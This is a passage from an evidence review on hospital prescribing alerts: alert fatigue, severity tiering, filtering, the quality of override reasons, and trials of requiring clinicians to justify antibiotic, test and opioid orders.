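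A claim that a change "reduced alert fatigue" therefore often means only that it reduced alerts or overrides. If researchers measure fatigue by the number of alerts, switching alerts off reduces it by definition, even if clinicians pay no more attention to the alerts that remain. Measuring it by the override rate causes a similar problem. For example, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* includes high override rates in its definition of alert fatigue, so fatigue in that sense can't explain why the rates are high.

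Ray and colleagues suggest comparing types of alert, because fatigue is a more plausible explanation if clinicians override every type at a similar rate, whatever its relevance. They cite an outpatient study in which interaction alerts had the highest share of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. Doctors in that study may have underestimated the danger of interactions in particular, perhaps because the alerts were badly designed. If so, making the severity clearer might help more than removing alerts, which could hide real dangers.

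One proposal is to measure alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other causes. Nobody has validated this measure. It would separate fatigue from sensible dismissal, but researchers would have to review charts over a long period. It would also be hard to use where clinicians have seen thousands of alerts over many years, because their attention may have declined before anyone measured a baseline.

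### Ranking alerts by severity

Researchers have tested few remedies by changing the alerts. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review of 60 articles, lists 75 factors that might affect whether clinicians accept an alert, but intervention studies had examined only 12 of them.

One of these is ranking alerts by severity, or tiering, as Partners did. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared 71,350 alerts at two academic hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service. Clinicians complied with 29% of alerts at the hospital that ranked them and 10% at the one that did not. For the most severe alerts the figures were 100% and 34%, but the first hospital used hard stops for these, so its clinicians had to comply. The moderately severe alerts, where compliance was again 29% against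 10%, better show the effect of ranking when clinicians can override.

Even that difference may have other causes, since the two hospitals had different doctors and patients. Wright and colleagues describe the same figures as the result of adding ranking to one system, and use them to argue that weaker ranking contributed most to the fall in acceptance at Brigham. A comparison between two hospitals supports that argument less strongly than a change within one system would.

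How well ranking works also depends on which alerts are in the top category. Leuven ranks its interaction alerts, and doctors have to type a reason and a password to override the most severe. Doctors still override most of these alerts, because the top category includes the blood-thinner rule. Ranking by drug pair also carries a risk for unusual patients, because an interaction that is mild for most people may be dangerous for someone frail, whose doctor will get only an unobtrusive note.

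### Using the patient's data

Software can also check whether an alert applies to the patient. At Leuven, a rule based on overlapping doses could in principle have allowed correct switches between blood thinners without an alert and still flagged the 88 patients who were on two at once.

Muylle and colleagues (2021) raised alert acceptance from 6.3% to 25.5% by using patient information and a separate time window for each interaction, according to the Leuven study. That is a much larger gain than Brigham got from hiding its mildest alerts. But Muylle's hospital also changed how it ranked and displayed alerts at the same time, so the patient data may explain only part of the gain. Fewer alerts can't explain it, because the number rose from 1,087 in the eight months before the change to 2,630 in the eight months after, according to the review of 60 articles.

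The main risk of using patient data to filter alerts is that the data may be missing or outdated. Almost a third of Leuven's most severe alerts concerned pairs of drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, and they appeared even when a recent heart tracing was normal. Hiding the alerts in those cases would eliminate many of them. But when pharmacists reviewed 3,959 overrides of these alerts, they recommended action in 146 cases because the tracing was abnormal or nobody had recorded one. A filter that treated a missing tracing as normal would hide some of the alerts that needed action.

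### Switching alerts off

A simpler option is to remove a whole category of alerts. In 2014 Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore switched off its intermediate-severity interaction alerts (*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, 2019). The share of medication orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Among orders with a single alert, acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, while acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7% and that of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. If volume had been the main cause of inattention, acceptance of duplicate-drug and allergy alerts should also have risen.

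Even the small gain for interaction alerts may be an artefact. The earlier figure covers both intermediate and severe alerts, while the later one covers only severe ones. If doctors had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and about 1.5% of intermediate ones, the average would have risen by the same amount without doctors paying more attention.

The change may also have had a downside. Doctors cancelled 398 orders in response to single interaction alerts in the five months before the change and 175 in the five months after. Nobody checked whether the 223 additional cancellations in the earlier period had protected patients or been unnecessary, and the study did not measure harm.

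The Dutch intensive care trial mentioned earlier provides better evidence. Showing only high-risk alerts reduced dangerous drug combinations. But four of the nine units had not used interaction alerts before, so the trial tested adding high-risk alerts in those units and removing lower-risk ones in the other five.

Hospitals can start by removing alerts that have little to do with safety. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, a hospital asked its doctors which alerts they found most problematic. The top two were a notice that pharmacists would not check prescriptions after a certain time and a warning that the hospital would be paid less for prescriptions with more than seven drugs. The hospital then removed two types of alert after judging that doing so posed minimal risk.

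Switching off alerts only for experienced doctors is risky. *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* cites a warning by van der Sijs and colleagues that experts also make mistakes because they get distracted or forget things. An expert may know about an interaction but still need a reminder that the patient takes the other drug.

### Alerts that do not interrupt

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that all four studies of passive alerts, which only display information, reported better prescribing. None of the four was randomised, so they may overstate the benefit. Among studies of interruptive alerts, 38 of 43 non-randomised studies reported an improvement, compared with 8 of 12 randomised trials.

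Passive alerts save clinicians time, but clinicians may not notice them. They work better for information a doctor might want while choosing a drug than for warnings about immediate danger.

### Filters built with machine learning

A machine-learning filter can learn from past records which alerts to show. The choice of what it learns to predict is critical.

Predicting which alerts clinicians will dismiss can help improve the alert rules. Siru Liu at Vanderbilt University Medical Center trained a model to do this using two years of responses, according to VUMC's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024). Liu then examined how the model made its predictions to find improvements to the rules, and staff can check these suggested changes.

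A filter that hid alerts based on such predictions would be more dangerous. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that models trained on users' responses may perpetuate poor decisions. At Leuven, doctors overrode 92% of the blood-thinner alerts, so a model trained on their responses could learn to hide nearly all of them, including those for the 88 patients on both drugs.

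The other option is to predict something about the patient. *SmartAlert* (Liang, 2025) describes a system that predicts when a repeat laboratory test will give a stable result and alerts the doctor that the test may be unnecessary. A wrong prediction could still discourage a useful test, but the model doesn't learn from doctors' habit of dismissing alerts.

*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that MedAware, a commercial product, produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the old rules at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. The alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to more than eight times as many prescribing changes. It is unclear whether the last figure is per alert or in total. If it is per alert, total changes fell by about 92%, but if it is the total, doctors acted on at most about one in 800 of the old alerts. In a separate study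 at two Boston centres, the existing software would not have produced 68% of MedAware's alerts, so such systems can also find problems that the usual rules miss.

Evidence on using AI to improve alerts is still limited. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* found only ten studies up to May 2023, three of which reported clinical outcomes as well as statistical performance. The share of alerts that were correct ranged from 9% to 100%. Researchers have also tried using large language models to improve decision support, but the study of allergy alerts found no work that used them to decide which alerts to suppress for a particular patient.

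Even a good filter will hide some alerts that matter. If a hospital has 100,000 alerts a year and one in eleven deserves action, a filter that keeps 99% of those will hide about 90. The hospital can find such errors by first running the filter without hiding anything and having someone review a sample of the alerts it would have hidden. It can also send doubtful alerts to a pharmacist instead of the doctor. At Leuven, a hospital with almost 2,000 beds, the pharmacists' daily medication review, which includes checking overrides, takes half of one full-time post.

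## What do clinicians write when a reason is compulsory?

When software requires a reason for an override, clinicians often enter whatever gets them past the screen. *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug-drug interaction alerts* (Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues, 2007) covers 291,890 overrides at six medical centres of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) in the year to June 2004. Alerts in the "critical" category accounted for 72% of the overrides and required a reason, yet 53% of the responses to them were "no reason provided".

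Pharmacists checked these prescriptions, so the reasons had a reader who could have used them. Grizzle and colleagues sorted the responses into 14 categories and rated whether they would help a pharmacist judge the risk to the patient. Only 20% of the reasons for critical alerts would. If the 53% also refers to critical alerts, fewer than half of the reasons that prescribers did give were useful:

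20 / (100 − 53) = 43%

A mandatory field can still lack a reason, because a simple form checks only that the user has entered something. Wright and colleagues, who cite the VA study, say that users given a compulsory text box often type a space or random characters.

### A menu with a way out

At the two Riyadh hospitals that Alsaidan and colleagues studied, the software used a menu instead. Doctors had to choose a reason from it every time they overrode an alert, and they did so 4.2 million times between June 2015 and December 2017.

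| What the doctor entered | Overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician Approved Override | 1,835,154 | 43.4% |
| No Overridden Reason Selected | 1,594,313 | 37.7% |
| Physician Reviewed Drug Interaction | 329,606 | 7.8% |
| Physician Clinical Judgement | 231,177 | 5.5% |
| Physician Addressed | 125,788 | 3.0% |
| Six other menu entries | 102,244 | 2.4% |
| Typed text | 13,461 | 0.3% |

The menu included "No Overridden Reason Selected", and choosing it satisfied the requirement. Alsaidan and colleagues recommend removing it, but that would probably achieve little unless the hospitals also rewrote the other ten entries. "Physician Approved Override" only repeats that a physician has overridden the alert. Apart from "Other", the rest record who made or reviewed the decision. None gives a fact about the patient, so a doctor with a good reason for overriding the alert could not have selected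 it from the menu.

Some of the reasons doctors chose can't have been accurate. They chose "Physician Reviewed Drug Interaction" 329,606 times but overrode only 310,096 interaction alerts, so at least 19,510 of those choices must have been for another kind of alert, such as a duplicate drug or an unusual dose.

After the menu, the software prompted clinicians to type text. Of the 13,461 typed entries, 68% were nonsense, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Only about one override in 1,000 came with a legible explanation. Some of these were no more informative than the menu ("allowed by doctor"), but one explained that a patient was struggling with refills due at different times and had received all the prescriptions that day.

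The number of alerts makes this behaviour easy to understand. Doctors treating inpatients overrode about three alerts for every medication they ordered, so the software required about three reasons per order, and few people would write a new explanation each time. Most of the alerts were for duplicate drugs. A doctor who wanted 9 mg of warfarin, a blood thinner, might have to combine tablets of different strengths and could get several duplicate alerts for one correct dose.

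Poor reasons also did not mean that the decisions were poor. Clinical pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overrides and judged 79% appropriate. The sample gave rare alerts far more weight than they had in practice, but the share was even higher for duplicate-drug alerts, at 32 of 37. A hospital that treated every blank or meaningless reason as a sign of carelessness would mostly investigate doctors who had done nothing wrong.

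### Reasons that are promises

Better menus offer reasons with some clinical content. Wright and colleagues collected a year of coded reasons for overriding interaction alerts from ten American sites. Two sites required a reason for every override. At the other eight, clinicians gave a reason for 37% of overrides, ranging from 8% to 82%.

Three categories made up 78% of the two million recorded reasons: "will monitor or take precautions" (40%), "not clinically significant" (20%) and "benefit outweighs risk" (18%). These figures are a limited guide to American doctors in general, because two-thirds of the reasons came from a single site that required them. Only half of the sites offered any version of the most common reason, "will monitor".

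The menus had between 3 and 100 entries. Together, the ten sites' menus listed 177 different reasons, half of which had nothing to do with drug interactions. A doctor dismissing an interaction alert might be able to choose "Patient is NOT pregnant" or "Barrett's esophagus". Many sites used one menu for every type of medication alert, in some cases because their software allowed only one.

Clinicians chose these irrelevant reasons 84,911 times, or for 4% of the overrides with a recorded reason. The true share of inaccurate reasons must be higher, since clinicians can also choose a relevant reason that is false. Wright and colleagues suspect that many users pick the top entry or a random one, but they could not test this because they had no data on how the menus appeared on screen. If they are right, the top entry works much like a default, and its popularity is weak evidence of why clinicians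 override alerts.

"Will monitor" is more informative than "Physician Approved Override", but the doctor still has to arrange the monitoring. Only one of the ten sites had linked any of these promises to an order, and only for a few interactions. At the other sites, the software recorded the intention, and the doctor had to remember to order the test separately. Making the test easy to order may not be enough, since Partners offered the tests with the alert and most of the charts that Slight's team checked still showed no monitoring.

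Promises are common in other countries and for other alerts. At the hospital in Medina, Alanazi and colleagues found that doctors said they would monitor the patient in 33% of overrides and adjust the dose in 27%. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times, and in 89% of cases they gave a reason that involved doing something later, such as repeating the measurement, reviewing the chart or talking to the patient. Many of these answers may have been honest. They suggest that the alert appeared before the clinician had done the work needed to act on it, and a hospital could fix that by showing the alert later in the visit.

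Other reasons are meant for a colleague who may never see them. Some of Wright's sites let doctors choose "Defer to pharmacist" or "Defer to primary physician", but the software did not necessarily notify that person. Each clinician could reasonably assume that someone else was dealing with the problem. Outpatient pharmacies seldom receive override reasons.

A doctor may override an alert even when they agree with it. One menu of override reasons included "Order this agent, will stop other drug". Some systems had no button in the alert for stopping the older drug, so a doctor who wanted to follow the advice had to override the alert, finish the new order and then remember to cancel the old one. Clinicians chose this or a similar reason nearly 12,000 times.

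### Coded or typed

A menu limits what doctors can report, and a natural experiment gives some idea of how much it leaves out. Two inpatient prescribing systems used the same drug-interaction database, but one offered coded reasons and the other a text box. Researchers compared the reasons given for 15,636 alerts over a year, counting only alerts that both systems issued and doctors had to acknowledge. The coded reasons matched the typed ones in only 46% of cases.

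Doctors with a text box gave many reasons that the menu lacked. They often wrote that the alert was inappropriate and explained why, which is what someone maintaining the rule would most want to know. The two groups of doctors may have differed in other ways, so the type of field may not explain the whole difference in their answers. Typed answers were much harder to count, because doctors wrote "will monitor as recommended" in 209 different ways and made many spelling mistakes.

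Small layout details also affect how much people type. *How to Develop and Implement a Computerized Decision Support System* describes software for prescribing antibiotics and similar drugs in two Swiss hospital systems. Prescribers first had to choose the condition they were treating from a menu. At one centre, a text box appeared only if they typed "Other", and very few found it. At the other centre, the box was easy to reach, and prescribers used it much more, often for conditions already on the menu.

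The centre that had hidden the text box for conditions displayed "other" clearly on a second menu, where prescribers justified departing from a recommendation, and they typed much more there. A low rate of typed reasons can therefore mean that the menu covers most cases or that the box is hard to find. Even a visible "Other" may attract little text. At Partners, Slight and colleagues found a typed explanation in only 18 of the 496 overrides they reviewed. In six of the 18, the doctor wrote that another clinician had recommended the drug.

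A redesigned menu can make the recorded reasons look much better. In *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts*, Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015) had 20 prescribers work through simulated orders with an old and a new design. The new design replaced a text box with a list of reasons, and also changed when users were asked for a reason and how they moved through the screens. Prescribers gave more clinically appropriate reasons with the new design (a median increase of three per person) and rated it more efficient. Five had trouble finding it at first, and three thought they could not override the alert at all.

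This result is weaker than it sounds because a list written by experts contains mostly acceptable answers, so a prescriber who picks one without thinking will often get credit for an appropriate reason. The simulation tested whether the reason was suitable, which matters to a pharmacist trying to understand an order, but it could not test whether prescribers would do what they promised for real patients.

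### Complaints that exposed broken alerts

The best argument for a text box comes from the comments that angry doctors write in it. A student researcher at Partners was reading override comments and noticed that some were unusually frustrated. The comments were stored for audits, but nobody sent them to the people who maintained the alerts. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) then examined the comments systematically in *Cranky comments*.

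The alerts were reminders and warnings based on the patient's record, such as a suggestion to prescribe a missing drug. Of the 282 rules that produced at least one alert in nearly two years, 120 had ten or more comments. Aaron and colleagues read up to 50 comments for each of these 120 rules and checked them against the patients' charts and the rule's logic. They classed 62 rules as broken and another 13 as improvable. These 75 rules were 27% of the 282, and rules with fewer than ten comments may also have had faults.

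A rule counted as "broken" if even one alert contradicted its stated logic, but some of the faults were serious. One rule was meant to warn about patients who took digoxin, a heart drug, and had low potassium or no recent potassium test. It also fired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (meaning the blood sample was damaged) where the rule expected a number. Doctors complained that the patient's potassium was normal. After the maintenance team corrected the rule, its weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474.

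Another rule prompted doctors to prescribe a beta blocker to patients with heart disease who were already taking one, carvedilol, because the database filed that drug under a slightly different class. One comment on this rule was "you are stupid". A third rule called for blood tests in patients who were using cyclosporine only as eye drops.

The number of complaints predicted poorly which rules were faulty. Aaron and colleagues ranked the 120 rules in several ways and counted the faulty ones in each top 20. A random order would have put about 12 faulty rules in the top 20.

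| Ranking method | Faulty rules in the top 20 |
|---|---|
| Share of alerts with a comment | 8 |
| Share of comments with words or punctuation that suggest annoyance | 16 |
| A simple statistical classifier trained on labelled comments | 17 |

The word list was nearly as good as the classifier and took much less work. The comments averaged only 25 characters, so Partners, the hospital group, began sending all of them to the maintenance team in a daily email, with the cranky ones highlighted. It did not use either method to replace reading the comments.

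This is good evidence for collecting comments but not for making them compulsory, because clinicians could leave the comment blank and those who wrote one usually had something to say. If Partners had required text every time, the useful complaints might have been hard to find among entries like Riyadh's "CCCC". Aaron and colleagues also recommend putting a contact link inside each alert, which would let annoyed users report a fault without requiring anything from other users.

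A menu entry could in principle do the same job with less reading. Rehr, Wong and colleagues (2018), in *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides*, tested this in the intensive care units of a large American hospital, where doctors could choose "Inaccurate warning" or skip the reason altogether. They chose it for 268 of 26,501 overrides, or 1%. Reviewers examined the 93 that involved doses, allergies or drug interactions:

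| Type of alert | "Inaccurate warning" overrides | Judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Allergy | 48 | 40 (83%) |
| Drug interaction | 15 | 0 |

Some of these overrides revealed errors that a hospital could fix. One patient's reaction to seafood was recorded as an iodine allergy, which triggered a warning about amiodarone, a heart drug that contains iodine. But staff corrected only one of the 48 allergy records during the patient's stay in intensive care. In the hospital's previous system, a doctor who said that the patient did not have the allergy could delete it immediately, whereas "Inaccurate warning" could lead to a correction only if someone read it later.

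The zero for interactions is partly due to how the reviewers judged overrides. They counted an override as inappropriate if the two drugs posed any risk to the patient, however rare the harm. By that standard, almost no interaction alert is inaccurate. The doctors may have meant that the risk was too small to matter for someone under constant observation.

Rehr and colleagues conclude that the entry "Inaccurate warning" is a useful way to find bad alerts. But they did not review overrides with other reasons or none, so we can't tell whether overrides with this entry are more likely to involve bad alerts than a random sample of overrides. There is some reason to doubt it for allergy alerts, because Slight's separate study found more than 96% of those overrides appropriate whatever the reason, compared with 83% in Rehr's study. But the patients and the reviewers' criteria may have differed.

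### Common wording and federal rules

Hospitals also can't easily compare their reasons, because each writes its own menu. AHRQ funded an attempt to fix this. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, drew on 30 articles and on 150 reasons supplied by hospitals and software companies. ("PC CDS" is patient-centred clinical decision support, which includes software that advises patients directly.) They grouped the reasons into six domains:

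- The advice does not apply to the patient.
- It arrives at the wrong time or reaches the wrong person.
- The user disagrees with the evidence behind it.
- The user is worried about its effects on health.
- It conflicts with the patient's preferences or values.
- It is inconvenient or impossible to follow.

Several of these reasons call for different fixes. A hospital might correct its data if an alert often fails to apply, or move the alert to a later screen if it comes too early. Existing menus were especially vague about patients' reasons. Many offered only "Patient refused", which does not distinguish a patient who fears side effects from one who can't afford the treatment.

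The taxonomy was for researchers and developers to use in analysis, and its categories were too abstract to show a busy doctor. In a follow-up, *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (2025), Boxwala, Correa and colleagues suggest short wordings for all 28 subcategories and ways to build them into existing data standards. They refined the wordings through four interviews and an expert panel, and list pilot tests in health systems as future work. Common wording would make it easier to compare hospitals, but doctors could still choose the first reason on the list.

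Federal rules could also encourage software companies to collect complaints. US certification rules for decision support, which are separate from the interaction check, have required software to let users record feedback on some interventions. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that ONC's final rule of October 2026 cuts 14 certification criteria and revises seven. Most of the rule takes effect in late December 2026, so the feedback requirement was still in force at the start of that month.

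What happens afterwards to the requirement to record user feedback depends on the revised text. ONC had proposed to delete an old criterion on clinical decision support and scale back the newer one that replaced it, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the final rule drops duties to disclose how predictive tools were built and to manage their risks. Those duties are separate from recording user feedback. The proposal is an unreliable guide to the final rule, since it would have removed 34 criteria and the final rule removed 14. Certification applies to the software, so it can require a place to put complaints but does not make a hospital read them.

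### What a reason field can be for

A hospital that wants to repair its alerts needs a few informative complaints and someone with the authority to change the rules, not a reason for every override. If each of the 4.2 million reasons in Riyadh took two seconds to enter, clinicians spent about 2,350 hours entering them, or roughly half an hour for each legible typed comment. An optional box could have served the same purpose in far less time, provided that someone read the entries. Wright and colleagues also recommend replying to people who complain, which would give them some reason to complain again.

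If a field is meant to explain a decision, someone has to read the explanation in time to use it. A pharmacist checking an order might find it useful to know that the patient has taken both drugs for a year or that the doctor has already ordered a blood test. A short menu written for that drug interaction could offer those facts as options, and the software could confirm some of them from the record. If a doctor defers to a colleague, Wright and colleagues would have the software ask for that person's name and require their approval of the order.

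A lawyer may also read the override reason, because it can serve as evidence that the doctor knew about a risk. A specific note about the patient should be more persuasive than a stock phrase the doctor has chosen hundreds of times.

Hospitals may also hope that having to give a reason will make doctors reconsider. The quality of the recorded reasons is a poor test of this, because a doctor who reconsiders and cancels the order records no reason. All the entries counted in these studies therefore come from clinicians who were not deterred by having to give one. One doctor typed "CCCC" to continue, but researchers can't tell from the log how many others changed the prescription instead. To find that out, they have to compare the orders of clinicians who must give a reason with those of clinicians who don't have to.

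## When does having to give a reason change the decision?

Making doctors respond to an alert does not by itself change what they order. Requiring them to type a reason that colleagues can read has worked better in some trials. In the best-known one, clinics that asked for a reason cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing by about 7 percentage points more than clinics that did not. Most of that advantage disappeared within a year after the researchers switched off the prompts. The successful trials changed several things at once, so it is still unclear which part of the prompt matters.

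### An alert that demanded an answer

Anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen raise the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested whether hospital clinicians would avoid the combination more often if they had to respond to the warning. The 16-month trial randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to either a commercial alert that needed no response or a customised one that did.

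Clinicians who had to respond to the alert dropped the drug that triggered it in 114 of 464 cases (25%), compared with 154 of 560 (28%) for those who saw the passive alert. After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the compulsory response (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). A large benefit is therefore unlikely, though the trial could have missed a modest one.

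Counting responses to alerts also misses a possible benefit. If a doctor stops ordering painkillers with warfarin to avoid having to answer the alert, no alert appears, so neither percentage includes that decision.

### A typed reason for antibiotics

Viruses cause most colds and other acute respiratory infections, so antibiotics usually do nothing for them. Daniella Meeker and colleagues tested three ways to discourage unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions among 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles (*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, 2016). One, called accountable justification, asked clinicians to type a reason for prescribing the antibiotic, which went into the patient's record.

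*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) describes how the prompt worked in a pilot for that trial. When a doctor prescribed an antibiotic for a respiratory infection, an alert appeared with a summary of the guideline, a box for a reason, and a notice that other clinicians would be able to see the answer. If the doctor left the box blank, the software added "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given" to the record, but it added nothing if the doctor cancelled the prescription.

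The other two interventions were a list of alternative treatments, which made no significant difference, and a monthly email. The email showed clinicians how their prescribing compared with that of the tenth of their colleagues who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics. MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* gives these rates of inappropriate prescribing:

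| Group | Before | During the trial | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education only (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | 11.0 |
| Typed reason | 23.2% | 5.2% | 18.1 |
| Comparison emails | 19.9% | 3.7% | 16.3 |

Meeker and colleagues estimated that the typed reason reduced prescribing by 7.0 points more than the fall in the control group, and the emails by 5.2 points more. MDedge reverses these two estimates, but prescribing fell by 18.1 points with the typed reason and 11.0 points in the control group, a difference of 7.1 points, which matches the larger estimate.

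Northwestern University Feinberg School of Medicine's summary, *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017), reports that the two interventions prevented one unnecessary prescription for every eight patients. That figure seems to add both effects together (7.0 + 5.2 = 12.2 percentage points). The typed reason alone prevented about one prescription in every 14 visits.

Withholding antibiotics did not clearly put patients at risk. About 0.4% of control patients came back within 30 days with a possible bacterial infection. The rate was higher only in the group whose doctors were both asked to type a reason and sent the emails, at 1.4%.

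### Why the control group improved too

Prescribing in the control group fell by almost half without any prompt, so the requirement to type a reason can't account for most of the 18-point fall in the clinics that had it.

Control clinicians had received some education about antibiotics. Meeker and colleagues also point out that these clinicians had been motivated enough to join a trial and knew researchers were monitoring them. The pilot gives an idea of how much these factors can matter, because some doctors in the same Chicago clinic declined to take part. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% among the 28 clinicians who joined, and from 35.3% to 28.6% among the ten who did not.

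The 6.7-point fall among non-participants may reflect a general trend. The participants' fall was nearly three times as large and occurred under every intervention. Persell and colleagues suspect a Hawthorne effect, meaning that people behave differently when they know they are being watched. Volunteers may also have been readier to change, and they received up to $300 a month to take part. Talk between colleagues is a less likely explanation, since the non-participants worked in the same clinic and changed much less.

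In the pilot, asking clinicians to type a reason had no detectable effect. Persell and colleagues used a factorial design, assigning each of the three interventions separately, so a clinician could have none, some or all of them. Fourteen clinicians were asked for a reason and 14 were not. The odds of an inappropriate prescription were almost identical in the two groups (odds ratio 0.98), but the confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 2.29. The 28 clinicians wrote only 46 inappropriate prescriptions between them in the trial year, which left little for any intervention to prevent. The pilot is therefore only weak evidence against asking for a reason, though it is good evidence that being in a study can change prescribing a great deal.

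### Tests for older patients

*Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (Persell, Petito and colleagues, 2024) reports a later trial that applied the same method to tests that older people seldom need. The trial randomised 60 practices in and around Chicago, with 371 clinicians, to education alone or to education plus alerts. The alerts ran for 18 months from September 2020.

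One alert appeared when a clinician ordered a prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test, a blood test for prostate cancer, for a man aged 76 or over. Another appeared for urine tests in women aged 65 or over who had no specific symptoms. Both described possible harms and prompted the clinician for a reason, which went into the chart under the heading "Testing Justification". A third alert warned about overtreating diabetes in patients aged 75 or over but did not prompt for a reason.

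| Yearly rate per 100 eligible patients | Alerts: before → after | Education only: before → after | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSA tests (reason requested) | 32.0 → 28.5 | 28.2 → 32.4 | −8.7 |
| Urine tests without a recorded indication (reason requested) | 33.7 → 24.2 | 27.3 → 24.9 | −5.5 |
| Diabetes overtreatment (no reason requested) | 20.0 → 16.7 | 15.9 → 15.9 | −1.4 |

The two alerts with a box for a reason had the larger effects. The box may not explain the difference, though, because leaving out a test is easier than changing the treatment of someone whose diabetes seems well controlled. Persell and colleagues also found that, among previously overtreated patients, poorly controlled diabetes was slightly more common in the alert group.

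In the adjusted estimates, PSA testing in the alert group hardly changed (−0.4), while testing in the other group rose by 8.2. The alerts therefore seem to have prevented an increase while clinics were recovering from the first months of the pandemic. Prostate biopsies, scans and new cancer diagnoses did not change significantly.

A urine test counted as unnecessary if the record contained no diagnosis or symptom to explain it, so a doctor could improve the figure by recording a symptom and ordering the same test. Recording a symptom also stopped the alert from appearing. Total urinalyses fell by 1.0 per 100 women, so some of the change was a real reduction in testing, but some probably came from more complete records.

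Doctors could have avoided the antibiotic prompt in a similar way, by recording a cold as something that warrants an antibiotic. There was no sign of this in the pilot. Diagnoses for which antibiotics are inappropriate made up 26.0% of respiratory visits in the year before the trial and 28.7% during it.

### After the prompts were gone

If doctors learn something or form a new habit from a prompt, the effect should continue after the prompt is removed. Jeffrey Linder and colleagues tested this by tracking the practices in the antibiotic trial for 12 months after the interventions ended. The rates below come from Medical Xpress (2017), and the starting figures differ slightly from those in the original trial report.

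| Group | When the interventions ended | 12 months later | Gap from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 14% | 12% | |
| Typed reason | 6.1% | 10.2% | About 8 points → 2 points |
| Comparison emails | 4.8% | 6.3% | About 9 points → 6 points |

The requirement to type a reason lost about three-quarters of its advantage over the control group. Roughly four of the six lost points came from doctors prescribing more again, and the other two came from continued improvement in the control group. The emails kept well over half of their advantage. According to Fierce Healthcare, the researchers think the emails may have made careful prescribing part of how doctors saw themselves. Doctors who had only been avoiding the justification box had less reason to hold back once it was gone.

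The results after the trial in older patients were more mixed. Petito and colleagues followed its practices for another year, as HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) describes. PSA testing rose again in the practices that lost the alerts but not in the others. The small difference in diabetes overtreatment disappeared, but the rate of unexplained urine tests stayed lower.

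Better record-keeping could explain why the urine result lasted. A doctor who has learnt to record "urinary frequency" before ordering a test may keep doing so, since it takes a few seconds and is good practice. Nobody has tested this. Petito and colleagues advise hospitals to keep such alerts or show them less often, and Linder likewise suggested that clinics might keep the antibiotic interventions permanently.

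### The opioid trials

In the antibiotic trial, doctors who had to give a reason also saw the guideline, and the control group had neither the requirement nor the guideline. *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians Avoid Unsafe Opioid Prescribing* (Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing the requirement alone. The trial covered 48 practices and 22,616 patients with new back pain, joint pain, headaches and similar complaints. Every doctor who started an opioid prescription for one of these patients was meant to see a short guideline. At half of the practices, doctors also had to type a justification and knew that it would be visible in the record.

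Doctors prescribed opioids to 4.2% of patients in the control group and 3.6% in the group where the only change was a requirement to type a reason. The main analysis compared all the practices that had the requirement with all those that didn't, and gave an adjusted odds ratio of 0.74 (0.46 to 1.18). The best estimate is a useful reduction, but the result is also compatible with no effect or a small increase.

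The trial had less statistical power than its designers planned. They expected doctors to prescribe opioids to about 20% of patients, but the rate was 3.1%, or 703 prescriptions. The prompt may not have appeared for many of these, since the alert records account for only 394. The prompt also lacked the statement that no justification had been given, because the committees that oversee the record systems asked the researchers to leave it out.

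Monthly comparison emails did better in this trial too, with an odds ratio of 0.60 (0.38 to 0.96). But the estimate was already 0.60 in the months before anyone received an email. Kraemer and colleagues suggest that doctors may have changed their behaviour in anticipation. The practices could also have differed from the start, which could equally have skewed the estimate for the typed reason. The researchers had no usable data from before the trial to check this.

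Another opioid trial, AESOPS-1, can't isolate the effect of requiring a typed reason. Its prompts combine accountable justification with defaults and precommitments, and clinicians also receive education, according to its registry entry on Veeva, which lists 555 participants.

### Short reasons and dropped orders

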